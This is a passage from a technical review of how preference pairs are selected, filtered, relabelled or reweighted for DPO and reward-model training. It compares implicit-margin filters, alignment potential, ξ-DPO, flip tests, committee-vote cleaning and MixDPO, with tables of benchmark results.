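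| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% | 16.8% | 17.5% | 19.5% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% | 17.9% | 18.1% | 19.4% |

The lowest tenth beat the full dataset in seven of the eight comparisons and narrowly lost the other. Its length-controlled win rate was about one point higher than a random tenth's on every dataset. Pang and colleagues report a standard error of 1.3 points for a similar win rate on the same benchmark, so each difference is weak evidence on its own, but an advantage on all four datasets is some evidence of a real, though small, effect. On Skywork, the lowest tenth beat the full dataset by 2.4 points, and a random tenth beat it by 1.5.

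Selecting a tenth of the Skywork data and training on it took 83 minutes, compared with 126 for training on all of it. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, training on the tenth took about 13 of the 83 minutes and computing margins took most of the rest. Training on a random tenth would therefore be much faster still.

The study also includes Selective DPO as a baseline, and its length-controlled win rate was no better than that of a random tenth of the data on any dataset. This isn't a fair test of the published filter, because the baseline discards 90% of the data and the published filter discards half. Qi and colleagues also describe the baseline as selecting pairs with large margins and low reward-model uncertainty, whereas the published filter, by Gao and colleagues, ranks pairs by held-out DPO loss.

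### The argument from gradients

The theoretical case for the method is that small-gap pairs have more effect on training. If $\Delta$ is the implicit margin before multiplying by $\beta$, the size of the update from one pair in DPO is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\left\lVert \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \theta} \right\rVert$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Qi and colleagues state that the middle factor, $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, is largest when the margin is zero. But like the weight in the reward-model loss, it keeps growing towards 1 as the margin becomes negative, as the paper's own limits show. They set negative margins aside because these mean that the model prefers the rejected response, and they make the argument for data where no margin is below zero.

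The selection rule in these experiments keeps pairs with negative margins and ranks the most negative first. A wrong label on such a pair produces as large an update as a correct one, so a large update isn't evidence that the pair is worth learning from.

The paper's entropy argument doesn't fit the rule either. The entropy of the predicted vote is 0.69 at a margin of zero and falls to 0.04 at +5 or −5. By this measure a pair with a margin of −5 is nearly worthless, yet the rule ranks it above a near-tie. The entropy argument therefore supports a different method, which is to select pairs with margins close to zero.

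Both arguments also use the selector's margins, although a different model is being trained. When DPO starts, the new model's implicit margins are all zero, so the middle factor is 0.5 for every pair. The selector's margin may predict which pairs will later be difficult for the new model, but it doesn't determine the size of the new model's updates. The last factor is close to zero when the two responses are almost identical, so these near-ties produce only small updates.

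The experiments could still be right for another reason, and the method holds up under some checks. On Skywork, reward models trained on pairs chosen by selectors from three model families reached 74.9% to 75.9% overall accuracy, compared with 71.9% for a random tenth of the pairs. Choosing the longest tenth gave 73.0%, so length can explain only part of the gain.

### What the lowest tenth contains

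If the selector disagrees with more than 10% of a dataset's labels, every pair in the lowest tenth has a negative margin. Disagreement that high seems likely, since about a quarter of the pairs in HH-RLHF had negative margins even under an ensemble trained on their labels. The "small-gap" subset would then consist mostly of pairs whose labels the selector disputes, with almost no near-ties.

The lengths of the selected responses are also consistent with this. An implicit margin adds up differences over all the tokens in a response, so longer responses tend to have margins further from zero. A rule that picked margins near zero would tend to select shorter responses, but the selected Skywork responses were about 7% longer than average. The selector's disagreement with the labels doesn't seem to come merely from a bias toward long answers, because the rejected response was 14% longer than the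 chosen one both in the selected pairs and in the whole dataset.

One experiment suggests that the very lowest margins are harmful. On SHP, the team varied the share of pairs they kept.

| Share of SHP kept, lowest margins first | Chat-Hard | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| 10% | 63.4% | 70.6% |
| 15% | 64.5% | 71.1% |
| 30% | 62.0% | 69.8% |
| 100% | 60.4% | 70.1% |

The lowest 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, more than twice the size of the selected tenth of Skywork or UltraFeedback, both of which gave overall scores above 73%. A shortage of data is therefore unlikely to explain the poor result at 5%. More likely, the most strongly disputed pairs include many wrong labels, which would be consistent with the damage Deng and colleagues found from pairs with the most negative reward-model margins. Training on only the pairs between the 5th and 10th percentiles would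 test this.

Even so, most labels in the lowest tenth must be usable. A reward model trained mainly on reversed labels should do worse than chance, and none of these models did overall. The two studies differ most on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Qi and colleagues' model scored 70.5% overall on RewardBench when trained on the lowest tenth, compared with 68.0% for a random tenth and 71.1% for all the pairs. Wang and colleagues' model, trained on their own lowest tenth of Anthropic's data, did worse than guessing.

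The lowest tenths of the two studies' rankings probably contain very different pairs. Wang and colleagues ranked pairs with reward models trained on the same dataset, so a negative margin meant that a label conflicted with the other labels. In the newer study, a negative margin means that a label conflicts with what a separate language model learned from other data. The studies also used different test standards. Wang and colleagues tested against the crowd workers' usual choice, and a label can conflict with that choice but still be right by RewardBench's standard.

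### A large reward-model margin and a small implicit one

Huang and colleagues combine two margins so that a pair doesn't qualify just because its responses are close. Their starting point is that, in a perfectly trained language model, each pair's implicit margin would equal its reward-model margin. The difference between the two then measures how much the model still has to learn from the pair. They call their measure alignment potential:

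$$|\text{reward-model margin}| - |\text{implicit margin}|$$

The score is high when the reward model clearly separates the two responses but the language model does not yet. To avoid training a model first, the method computes the implicit margin from the average log-probability per token, without a reference model. This margin therefore shows which response the language model would more readily write, rather than how preference training has changed it.

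The first two pairs in the table are from the paper, and the other two are invented. The Zulu pair is the mislabelled one mentioned earlier. The text doesn't give a name for the soldiers, so "No answer" is correct, but the reward model scores a wrong answer higher.

| Pair | Reward-model margin | Implicit margin | Signed difference | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Tabasco the same as hot sauce? | 6.9 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
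| Zulu soldiers (wrong label) | 6.2 | −5.5 | 11.7 | 0.7 |
| Clear difference the model hasn't learned | 6.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Near-tie | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If a developer could keep only one pair, the choice would depend on the selection rule. Choosing the largest reward-model margin selects the Tabasco pair, and choosing the smallest absolute implicit margin selects the near-tie. Ranking by signed difference selects the Zulu pair, as does choosing the lowest signed implicit margin. Ranking by alignment potential selects the third pair, from which the model has the most to gain.

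Using absolute values protects against the wrong label in the Zulu pair, but it also drops hard pairs on which the language model has a strong preference for the wrong response. The alignment potential would still have been 0.7 if the reward model had been right and the language model wrong. The measure favors pairs on which the language model's preference is weak and the reward model's is strong. The team had GPT-4 judge 1,000 pairs from the top tenth under each ranking, and its judgments matched the labels notably more often for pairs chosen by alignment potential than for pairs chosen by signed difference.

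In their main selection experiment, Huang and colleagues kept about 24,000 pairs, 40% of a dataset, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B on them with SimPO. Compared with a random 40%, selecting by alignment potential raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.5 points for Llama and 6.2 for Gemma, and the Arena-Hard win rate by 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting only by a large reward-model margin or only by a small implicit margin helped less, but both worked on the same data even though the two recommendations sound contradictory. Because the baseline was a random subset, the comparison doesn't show whether any of these selections beat the full dataset.

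Alignment potential's advantage over reward-model margins was less consistent on new data. The team had the language models rewrite existing prompts, then added 10,000 of the resulting pairs to the training data. On Llama, choosing those pairs by alignment potential instead of reward-model margin raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.9 points with DPO and 2.6 with SimPO. On Gemma, the gains were only 0.6 and 0.1 points. The method also has an extra setting, the weight given to the implicit margin, which the researchers adjusted to the dataset.

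They also prove that choosing the pairs with the largest gap between current and target margins can more than halve the number of training steps. In their simplified model, with ten possible responses to a prompt, a step on a random pair removes 10% of the remaining squared error on average, while a step on the pair with the largest gap removes at least 20%. The proof assumes that the learner knows the true rewards and trains on the true preference probabilities. It shows why hard pairs with reliable labels are efficient to learn from, but it doesn't cover a reward model that makes mistakes, so the practical version uses a different formula.

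### Close pairs with reliable labels

Label reliability is also central to *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which argues that a strong reward model can rank two similar responses correctly, and that datasets labeled by such models contain close pairs that are still informative. On this view, the developer should keep these pairs but avoid training the model to separate the two responses too strongly.

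Their analysis concerns SimPO, which uses average log-probabilities per token and asks the chosen response to lead by a target amount. If $a_c$ and $a_r$ are the averages for the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(a_c - a_r) - \gamma\big)$$

A higher $\gamma$ requires a larger lead. Fan and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on low-gap and high-gap data with three values of $\gamma$, and measured win rates with GPT-4.

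| Data | $\beta$ | $\gamma = 6$ | $\gamma = 3$ | $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low gap | 2 | 3.2% | 46.9% | 49.5% |
| High gap | 10 | 31.5% | 30.7% | 30.2% |

The same low-gap data looked useless at one setting and better than the high-gap data at another. Part of this contrast comes from $\beta$, which also differed between the two datasets. The loss sets a target lead in log-probability of $\gamma/\beta$. At $\gamma = 6$, the target was 3 for the low-gap data and 0.6 for the high-gap data, five times as large for the low-gap pairs. The experiment still shows that a comparison of close and clear pairs can depend heavily on the training settings. A team that tunes its settings on a full dataset and then trains on only the close pairs may conclude that the pairs are bad when the problem is a target that doesn't suit them.

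The paper's own method, ξ-DPO, divides the difference between the two averages by the size of their sum, which keeps the margin between −1 and 1. It then sets a target based on the model's margins before training. Pairs already beyond the target, which are the clearest ones, have little further influence. The target is the 95th percentile of the initial margins for data classed as low-gap and the 99.9th for high-gap data. Using the 99.9th percentile on a low-gap dataset reduced the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 57.5% to 19.2%, and the model began to repeat itself. On a high-gap dataset for Mistral, the 99.9th percentile worked better than the 95th, with 33.2% against 29.3%.

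The names "low-gap" and "high-gap" may be misleading, though. Fan and colleagues call a dataset low-gap if the stronger reward model labeled it and high-gap if the weaker one did, because the stronger model supposedly produces smaller gaps. But the initial margins in their two Llama datasets have almost the same spread. The middle 90% runs from −0.26 to 0.35 in the low-gap dataset and from −0.28 to 0.33 in the high-gap one. It may matter more that the stronger reward model makes fewer mistakes.

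The choice of reward model for labeling could matter a lot. In the reported results for plain DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 40.2% with labels from the weaker reward model and 51.9% with labels from the stronger one. That gain of almost 12 points came without filtering and is larger than the gains from most filters. None of these experiments tests training without the close pairs, so they don't show how much those pairs contributed.

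The team also trained a model to turn questions into database queries. The chosen responses contained the correct query, and a larger model wrote the rejected ones to make the pairs close. Accuracy rose from 51.0% to 69.0% with ξ-DPO and to 68.7% with SimPO. Close pairs can therefore be useful when the label is based on a correct answer, although the experiment did not compare them with clearer pairs.

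### Why opposite selections can both work

Whether disputed pairs help depends on who is usually wrong in a dispute. Suppose a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, and the selector prefers the better response with probability $a$, whether or not the label is right. Among the pairs where selector and label disagree, the share of wrong labels is

$$\frac{e\,a}{e\,a + (1-e)(1-a)}$$

| | Selector is right 60% of the time | Selector is right 90% of the time |
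|---|---|---|
| 5% of labels are wrong | 7% | 32% |
| 25% of labels are wrong | 33% | 75% |

With clean labels and a weak selector, 93% of the disputed pairs are labeled correctly and can teach a model preferences that the selector gets wrong. With noisy labels and a strong selector, three quarters of the disputed pairs are mislabeled, and a developer should remove or correct them. Removing disputed pairs can therefore help or harm, depending on the dataset and the selector. This calculation doesn't account for mistakes that selectors and labels share, which are common in practice.

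The results on the four datasets fit this explanation fairly well. Selecting the lowest tenth improved DPO's length-controlled win rate most on Skywork, whose developers had already chosen its pairs from larger public collections. On UltraFeedback, which has known labeling errors, it made no difference. With only four datasets and such small effects, this could be a coincidence.

Two studies on UltraFeedback also allow a rough comparison between keeping the tenth of pairs with the highest margins and keeping the tenth with the lowest. Deng and colleagues kept the highest tenth by combined margin and raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B by 2.2 points over the full dataset. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* kept the lowest tenth and found no gain on this measure. Both selections raised the raw win rate, by 3.8 and 2.7 points respectively.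 This suggests that some of the benefit came from training on fewer pairs, since in the newer study even a random tenth did slightly better than the full dataset on raw win rate. The starting models and judges were different, but these results give no reason to prefer the lowest margins on UltraFeedback.

Pang and colleagues found that DPO did worse on UltraFeedback pairs with small rating gaps than on those with large ones. This is consistent with the results for low implicit margins, because a small rating gap suggests a near-tie, while a very negative implicit margin suggests a mislabelled or hard pair.

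Which pairs are most useful also depends on how much of the data a team keeps. A team that discards half of the pairs still has many kinds of easy comparison. The easiest 10% may mostly repeat the same few lessons, which makes harder pairs relatively more valuable. Differences between judges are less likely to explain the conflicting results, because each study used one judge for all its comparisons.

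### Where a loss of fine discrimination would show

Most studies of filtering for DPO report win rates in chat, where a model can improve by being clearer or more thorough. If filtering removes pairs that teach subtle points of accuracy, the harm is more likely to show up on other tests. When Pang and colleagues reran Selective DPO, the filtered Mistral model scored 46.0% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, while plain DPO scored 53.1%. Mistral scored 42.9% before either kind of training, so filtering lost most of DPO's gain. But on Llama-3-8B, the filtered model did slightly better than plain DPO (53.9% against 53.5%). On three broader tests of knowledge and common sense, filtering made little difference to Llama and slightly improved Mistral.

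Pang and colleagues also cite *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of two training algorithms, as evidence that removing difficult pairs can harm DPO on trustworthiness tasks. They give no figures from it and don't say how it defined difficulty. Their own mixed TruthfulQA results are more useful for judging whether the harm is general.

The most direct tests of reward models use responses closely matched in quality or style. *RM-Bench* (2024) compares correct responses with ones that contain subtle errors, and varies length and formatting so that a reward model can't rely on style. *RewardBench 2* (2025) mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the best of four responses. One part also checks whether it gives similar scores to several equally good answers while still ranking them above wrong ones. That part is especially relevant to near-ties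 because a model trained on forced choices may learn to distinguish responses by differences that don't matter.

None of the selection experiments in the four papers compared here uses either test. A useful study would train reward models on equal numbers of pairs, with and without the close ones, and report accuracy separately for each subject. An overall score could easily hide the effect, as it would have hidden the opposite results for Chat-Hard and Reasoning on Skywork.

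## Can a filter tell a mislabelled pair from a hard one?

Removing disputed pairs helps if their labels are wrong but wastes good data if the pairs are only hard. To find out which is true, two teams reversed all the labels in a disputed group and retrained their models. This greatly improved Wang and colleagues' reward models but did not improve Gao and colleagues' language model. The two results are compatible, and neither shows how many of the labels were wrong.

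### What a flip test measures

Suppose a group contains 100 pairs, each with a right answer, and a share $w$ of the labels is wrong. With the original labels, $100(1-w)$ pairs push the model towards the better response and $100w$ push it away, so the net push is $100(1-2w)$. Reversing the labels changes the sign of the net push, and removing the group makes it zero.

| Wrong labels | Labels kept | Group removed | Labels reversed |
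|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +80 | 0 | −80 |
| 45% | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| 55% | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| 84% | −68 | 0 | +68 |

Reversing the labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If 45% are wrong, the labels are barely better than chance, but reversing them still makes the model slightly worse, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the pairs aren't mislabelled. With a 55/45 split, it would take about 270 labels to show reliably which kind of response they favor.

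The two teams reversed the labels on very different groups of pairs. Wang and colleagues reversed the 20% of HH-RLHF with the lowest margins. On their validation pairs, GPT-4 disagreed with 84% of the labels at the lowest margins but only 46% at margins near zero, so more than half the labels in a group from the bottom of the ranking could easily be wrong. Gao and colleagues reversed the hardest 40% of a cleaner dataset. Even if 84% of the labels in the hardest tenth of that dataset were wrong, and 33% in the next three tenths, only 46% of the labels in the whole group would be wrong. Reversing the whole group would then create more errors than it fixed, although reversing only the hardest tenth would work.

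In this simple account, removing a group of pairs never works better than both keeping it and reversing its labels. Gao and colleagues found that removal did beat both, so the pairs must have done harm beyond the net direction of their labels. The harm could come from noise, if close to half the labels are wrong, from likelihood displacement, or from tasks beyond the model's ability. A further run that gives the group random labels would help. If the original labels work better than random ones, fewer than half are wrong. If removal works better than random labels, the group does harm even when its labels favor neither response on average.

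### Asking careful raters again

A more direct test is to have several careful raters judge a sample of the rejected pairs, then judge the same pairs again a few weeks later. The raters shouldn't see the original labels, and the order of the two responses should vary. The examples from earlier would give these results:

| Kind of pair | Example | Votes of careful raters | Same raters asked again |
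|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | Days in February 2028 | Settle on the opposite label | Repeat their answers |
| Near-tie | Two subject lines for an email | Stay near 50/50 | Often change their answers |
| Contested | What to tell a friend about her novel | Stay split | Repeat their answers |
| Hard | Whether $2^{11}-1$ is prime | Settle on the original label | Repeat their answers |

A single round of ratings can't distinguish near-ties from contested pairs, and raters can even appear to agree on a near-tie. If five raters choose at random, at least four will choose the same response on 37.5% of pairs. A second round helps because a rater who chooses at random repeats the first choice only half the time. If raters with real preferences repeat 90% of their choices, at least four of the five will repeat their choice on 92% of contested pairs, compared with 19% of near-ties. With the 68% consistency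 in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the figure for contested pairs would fall to 49%, so the test needs more raters when people are unsure of their preferences.

Hard pairs need raters who have enough time, and sometimes a calculator or expert knowledge, to check the answer. A rater who doesn't factor 2047 may prefer the fluent false response, and the pair will then look mislabelled.

Raters should also judge a sample of the pairs that the filter kept, because the rejected pairs alone don't show how many wrong labels it missed. Suppose a filter rejects 20,000 of 100,000 pairs, and raters find that 60% of the rejected pairs and 5% of the kept ones are mislabelled. The filter has removed 12,000 mislabelled pairs and 8,000 that weren't mislabelled, and has left 4,000 mislabelled pairs in the data.

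The human checks in *Skywork-Reward-V2* come close to this design. People agreed with 57% of the label reversals made by an older reward model. That could mean 57% of the original labels were wrong and the rest were right. It could also mean 14% were wrong and the other 86% were near-ties on which people chose at random. Repeated votes would distinguish these possibilities, which matter to a developer deciding whether to delete the pairs.

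Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, read 50 pairs from HelpSteer2 that a committee of reward models had disputed and 50 that it had accepted. Many of the disputed pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. The responses to these prompts were usually generic or made up, so a model would learn little from either label. Some other disputed pairs had correct labels. The researchers relied on their own reading rather than repeated votes, and they don't report how many pairs fell into each group.

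### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

Yeh and Li also built PrefCleanBench, which compares 13 ways to clean preference data under the same training settings. The methods follow eight rules, five of which have one version that removes the flagged pairs and another that reverses their labels.

| Rule | How it selects pairs | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | Flags a pair if GPT-4o scores the rejected response higher | Remove or reverse |
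| Own-data margin | Flags the lowest 10% to 40% by average margin from eight models trained on the same dataset | Remove or reverse |
| Unanimous vote | Flags a pair if six public reward models all score the rejected response higher | Remove or reverse |
| Majority vote | Flags a pair if at least four of the six do | Remove or reverse |
| IFD gap | Flags the lowest 10% to 40% by the difference in IFD between the two responses | Remove or reverse |
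| IFD | Flags chosen responses with an IFD above 1, then those with the lowest values | Remove |
| Complexity | Keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags | Remove |
| Diversity | Keeps 6,000 prompts that add new tags | Remove |

IFD stands for instruction-following difficulty, and measures how much a prompt helps a language model predict a response:

$$\text{IFD}(x,y) = \frac{\text{perplexity of } y \text{ given } x}{\text{perplexity of } y \text{ alone}}$$

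Perplexity is higher for text that the model predicts less well, so an IFD above 1 means that the prompt doesn't help the model predict the response. The last three rules in the table don't compare the two responses, so they can't detect a wrong label.

In the main experiment, Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on four datasets. Three appeared in earlier experiments, and the fourth, PKU-SafeRLHF, has about 81,000 pairs with harmful prompts. A reward model outside the committee scored the models' answers. GPT-4o also compared their answers to 200 prompts with those of a model trained on the uncleaned data. Each cell below gives the average reward, followed by the share of comparisons that the model trained on cleaned data won or tied.

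| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Judge model, remove | 6.11 (49.0%) | 4.19 (67.5%) | 6.93 (73.0%) | 5.66 (47.0%) |
| Judge model, reverse | 5.77 (57.0%) | 3.99 (58.5%) | 5.75 (62.5%) | 5.30 (51.5%) |
| Own-data margin, remove | 6.33 (68.0%) | 3.89 (68.0%) | 6.48 (66.5%) | 6.53 (63.5%) |
| Own-data margin, reverse | 5.25 (52.0%) | 4.11 (69.0%) | 6.13 (64.5%) | 5.21 (46.5%) |
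| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 (61.5%) | 4.05 (63.0%) | 3.27 (52.5%) | 5.21 (52.0%) |
| Unanimous vote, reverse | 6.84 (62.5%) | 4.02 (63.0%) | 3.20 (55.5%) | 5.37 (42.0%) |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 (70.5%) | 4.25 (65.0%) | 8.48 (77.0%) | 6.83 (75.0%) |
| Majority vote, reverse | 7.01 (69.5%) | 4.03 (63.5%) | 3.18 (55.0%) | 5.46 (49.5%) |
| IFD gap, remove | 5.82 (73.0%) | 3.99 (69.0%) | 7.11 (77.0%) | 6.75 (65.0%) |
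| IFD gap, reverse | 5.33 (56.5%) | 4.07 (65.0%) | 5.23 (66.0%) | 5.50 (47.5%) |
| IFD, remove | 3.97 (38.5%) | 3.84 (58.0%) | 6.24 (67.5%) | 5.83 (53.0%) |
| Complexity | 6.72 (76.0%) | 4.00 (63.5%) | 7.03 (78.0%) | 6.52 (55.0%) |
| Diversity | 6.77 (69.5%) | 3.91 (63.5%) | 7.17 (71.0%) | 6.68 (62.5%) |

Removing the pairs that a majority of the committee disputed gave the highest average reward on every dataset. The gain over no cleaning was large on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF but only 0.14 on UltraFeedback and 0.33 on HelpSteer2. The percentages are less informative than average reward because ties count in favor of the cleaned model, so a method that changes nothing would score above 50%. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods scored at least 58%, but only three had a higher average reward than no cleaning.

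Removal gave a higher reward than reversal in 16 of 20 comparisons. Reversal beat no cleaning in only three, once by just 0.005 and twice when the committee's votes were used on HH-RLHF. By the logic of the flip test, more than half of the labels that the committee disputed there were probably wrong, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' result on the same dataset. Reversal worked better than removal when all six reward models had to dispute a label, but removal worked better when a bare majority was enough, probably because the additional pairs included more correct labels.

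The flip test gives only an approximate reading because Yeh and Li trained each model to imitate the chosen responses before DPO, so reversing a label also changed which response the model imitated. Some results on PKU-SafeRLHF are also hard to explain. Majority vote removes every pair that unanimous vote removes, plus others, yet it raised the reward to 8.48 while unanimous vote cut it to 3.27. A failed training run or a data-processing error seems a more likely cause of this gap than the extra pairs.

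In other experiments, majority vote with removal raised the average reward in 30 of 32 cases across eight training algorithms and the four datasets. Across five base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, it did so in 15 of 20 cases. It raised the average reward for all five models on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but for only three on UltraFeedback and two on HelpSteer2.

Keeping the 6,000 most complex prompts also raised the reward in 25 of the 32 cases across different algorithms, even though this rule ignores the labels and discards 96% of HH-RLHF. So some of the gain from cleaning may come from better prompts or less training. A random subset would help separate these effects, but PrefCleanBench doesn't include one.

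The result for majority vote also depends somewhat on which reward model scores the answers. With a second reward model, majority vote ranked first on all four datasets. With a third, it ranked first on HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, but every cleaning method scored below no cleaning on UltraFeedback. The third model belongs to the same series as one committee member, so any shared bias should have favored the committee.

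For the two rules that need a cut-off, Yeh and Li recommend removing 20% to 30% of the data. But in four of the eight combinations of rule and dataset, the average reward was highest when they removed only 10%. The best cut-off probably depends on the rule as well as the number of wrong labels.

### One judge or several?

Yeh and Li conclude that several judges identify unreliable pairs better than one, because their committee did better than GPT-4o. They read 100 pairs from HH-RLHF on which the committee and GPT-4o disagreed, and found that the two responses were usually similar in quality, and that in some pairs both contained harmful advice. They argue that a single judge keeps such a pair about half the time, while a committee is more likely to remove it because its members split their votes.

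The voting rule doesn't support this explanation. If six models vote at random, at least four will dispute the label only 34% of the time, while a single model choosing at random will dispute it 50% of the time. The committee would therefore remove fewer of these pairs than a single judge would. The committee may do better because its members are more accurate. Yeh and Li picked them for their high scores on RewardBench. Cleaning the data with each member separately would test this.

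The number of models can't be the whole explanation either. The own-data margin averages eight models, but removing pairs by that margin gave a lower reward than majority vote on all four datasets. Those eight models were trained on the labels they were supposed to check, whereas the committee's members came from different developers and were trained on different data. But the committee's members aren't fully independent, because three of the six build on the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

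### An audit of five public datasets

In *When Data is the Algorithm*, the reward model's scores contradicted some labels in most kinds of task. They matched only 70% to 80% of the labels in four of the five datasets (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2). Agreement was higher for Code-Preference-Pairs, whose developers knew which response was better because they made the rejected programs by inserting bugs into working ones. Even in that dataset, some pairs had small margins because both programs did the same thing and the chosen one only had more comments.

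A dispute rate doesn't show whether the label or the reward model is wrong. If 5% of labels are wrong and the reward model is right 80% of the time, it will dispute 23% of the labels. It will also dispute 23% if 20% of labels are wrong and it is right 95% of the time. The audit calls its reward model independent, but the model had trained on UltraFeedback, which also supplied part of TuluDPO. A model that had never seen those labels might dispute more.

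The researchers then removed the disputed pairs and trained two language models on the rest. The table shows the average score on 14 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and instruction following.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B: all pairs | Llama-3.1-8B: disputed pairs removed | Qwen-2.5-7B: all pairs | Qwen-2.5-7B: disputed pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 54.94 | 59.56 | 60.48 |
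| ORPO | 52.09 | 52.96 | 58.52 | 59.09 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 52.85 | 58.39 | 59.04 |
| HelpSteer2 | 50.44 | 51.36 | 57.02 | 58.56 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 50.62 | 58.11 | 58.82 |

The gains are small, between 0.5 and 1.5 points, but they appear in all ten comparisons. They are good evidence because most of these tests have known answers, so a bias shared by the filter and a judge model can't produce them.

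On another dataset, HelpSteer3, removing disputed pairs raised the average by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. Keeping only the 40% of pairs with the largest margins lowered it by 1.1 and 0.7. The stricter filter also left less data, which may explain some of the loss. Still, the result favors filtering by the sign of the margin over removing every close pair.

The team also built a new dataset, UltraMix, from the five. They kept pairs with well-written prompts if the reward model agreed with the label and gave the chosen response a high enough score. Training on this first version of 170,000 pairs gave slightly better average results than training on TuluDPO, but Llama did worse on mathematics, programming and instruction following. The filter had removed too many useful examples. The team added 17,000 pairs, mainly on mathematics and programming, and then 3,000 information-seeking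 and reasoning pairs with prompts of only average quality.

The final 190,000 pairs are 30% fewer than in TuluDPO, yet they raised eight language models' average scores by 1.1 to 2.5 points. The reward-model filter does not account for all of the gain. Llama scored 51.7 when trained on a mixture built from the five datasets with only this filter, compared with 54.0 for TuluDPO. It scored 52.9 when the mixture was built with the other steps but not the filter.

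### Signals that might separate error from difficulty

Since few developers can afford to have people judge every disputed pair several times, they need cheaper signals. An ensemble's average margin and spread can help. A strongly negative average with a small spread suggests a wrong label, an average near zero with a small spread suggests a near-tie, and a large spread suggests a pair that some of the models find hard. To see where this fails, write the margin that model $i$ gives a pair as

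$$m_i = m + b + \varepsilon_i$$

where $m$ is the true margin, $b$ is an error that all the models share, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the individual error of one model. Averaging many models removes $\varepsilon_i$ but leaves $b$, and the spread measures only $\varepsilon_i$. Suppose the true margin is +1, but every model underrates short answers by 3 points. The average will be about −2 however many models the developer adds, and if the individual errors are small, a correctly labeled pair will look like a confident case of mislabelling. Contested pairs can also have large margins with little spread, because models trained on the same majority labels learn the same preference.

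The stable learning order that Gao and colleagues found doesn't rule out wrong labels, because a mislabelled pair would conflict with the other pairs in every run. The change in a held-out pair's implicit margin during training may be more informative. The margin should become more negative on a mislabelled pair as the model learns from the rest of the data, but stay close to zero on a near-tie or a pair beyond the model's ability. This test fails when a hard pair has misleading surface features. If confident answers usually win in the training data, the margin on the prime-number pair will also become more negative, even though its label is correct.

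Comparing models of different sizes could help tell a mislabelled pair from a hard one. If a model with 3 billion parameters scores the rejected response higher, but one with 14 billion scores the chosen response higher, the pair was probably hard for the smaller model. If the larger model scores the rejected response higher by an even wider margin, a labelling error is more likely. For a fair comparison, both models should train on the same data and score the same held-out pairs. But a larger model may also learn the raters' biases more thoroughly, and some questions will be too hard for both.

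Agreement between unrelated judges is probably the most useful of these signals, but its value depends on how independent their mistakes are. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and each judge picks the better response 80% of the time. The table shows what share of the labels disputed by every judge are wrong. The last column assumes that a shared bias makes all the judges choose the worse response on 10% of pairs, and that their other mistakes are independent.

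| Judges who all dispute the label | Independent mistakes | Shared bias on 10% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 64% | 42% |
| 3 | 88% | 41% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 33% |

If the judges make mistakes independently, a label that all six dispute is almost certainly wrong. If they share the bias, two thirds of the labels they all dispute are correct. Adding judges eventually makes the result worse, because at least one of them is more likely to miss a real error and break the unanimous vote, while pairs affected by the bias are still disputed unanimously.

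Developers therefore need to check whether judges make the same mistakes on the same pairs. *When Data is the Algorithm* compares its reward model with a second one and finds similar distributions of margins on two datasets. Similar distributions don't show whether the two models dispute the same pairs, or whether either is right when they do. Developers could find shared mistakes on factual questions by testing the judges on pairs with verified answers. For style, a developer who suspects that the judges favour longer responses could shorten the longer response without removing content and see whether the judges still dispute the label. This finds only the biases that the developer thinks to test, so people still need to judge a sample of the rejected pairs.

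## What can be done with these pairs instead of discarding them?

Developers often can't tell whether a disputed pair is mislabelled or hard. Instead of deleting it or training on it as usual, they can train on it with a different loss, soften its label, or pay someone to review it again.

### Fine-tuning on the chosen response

Pang and colleagues argue that close pairs contain useful material that the DPO loss handles badly. Their method MixDPO sorts pairs by rating gap and trains with DPO from the largest gap down to a threshold. Below the threshold, it switches to supervised fine-tuning, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and ignores the rejected one. This avoids likelihood displacement, because the loss falls only if the chosen response becomes more likely.

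At the default threshold of 0.5, MixDPO uses 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs for fine-tuning. The table compares its AlpacaEval 2 win rates with those of plain DPO on all pairs.

| Model | Length-controlled: plain DPO | Length-controlled: MixDPO | Raw: plain DPO | Raw: MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.37% | 14.42% | 16.77% | 36.65% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.14% | 7.67% | 4.72% | 6.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.38% | 3.45% | 3.60% | 5.59% |
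| Llama-3-8B on Argilla's 7,000 pairs | 2.90% | 9.23% | 12.17% | 20.62% |

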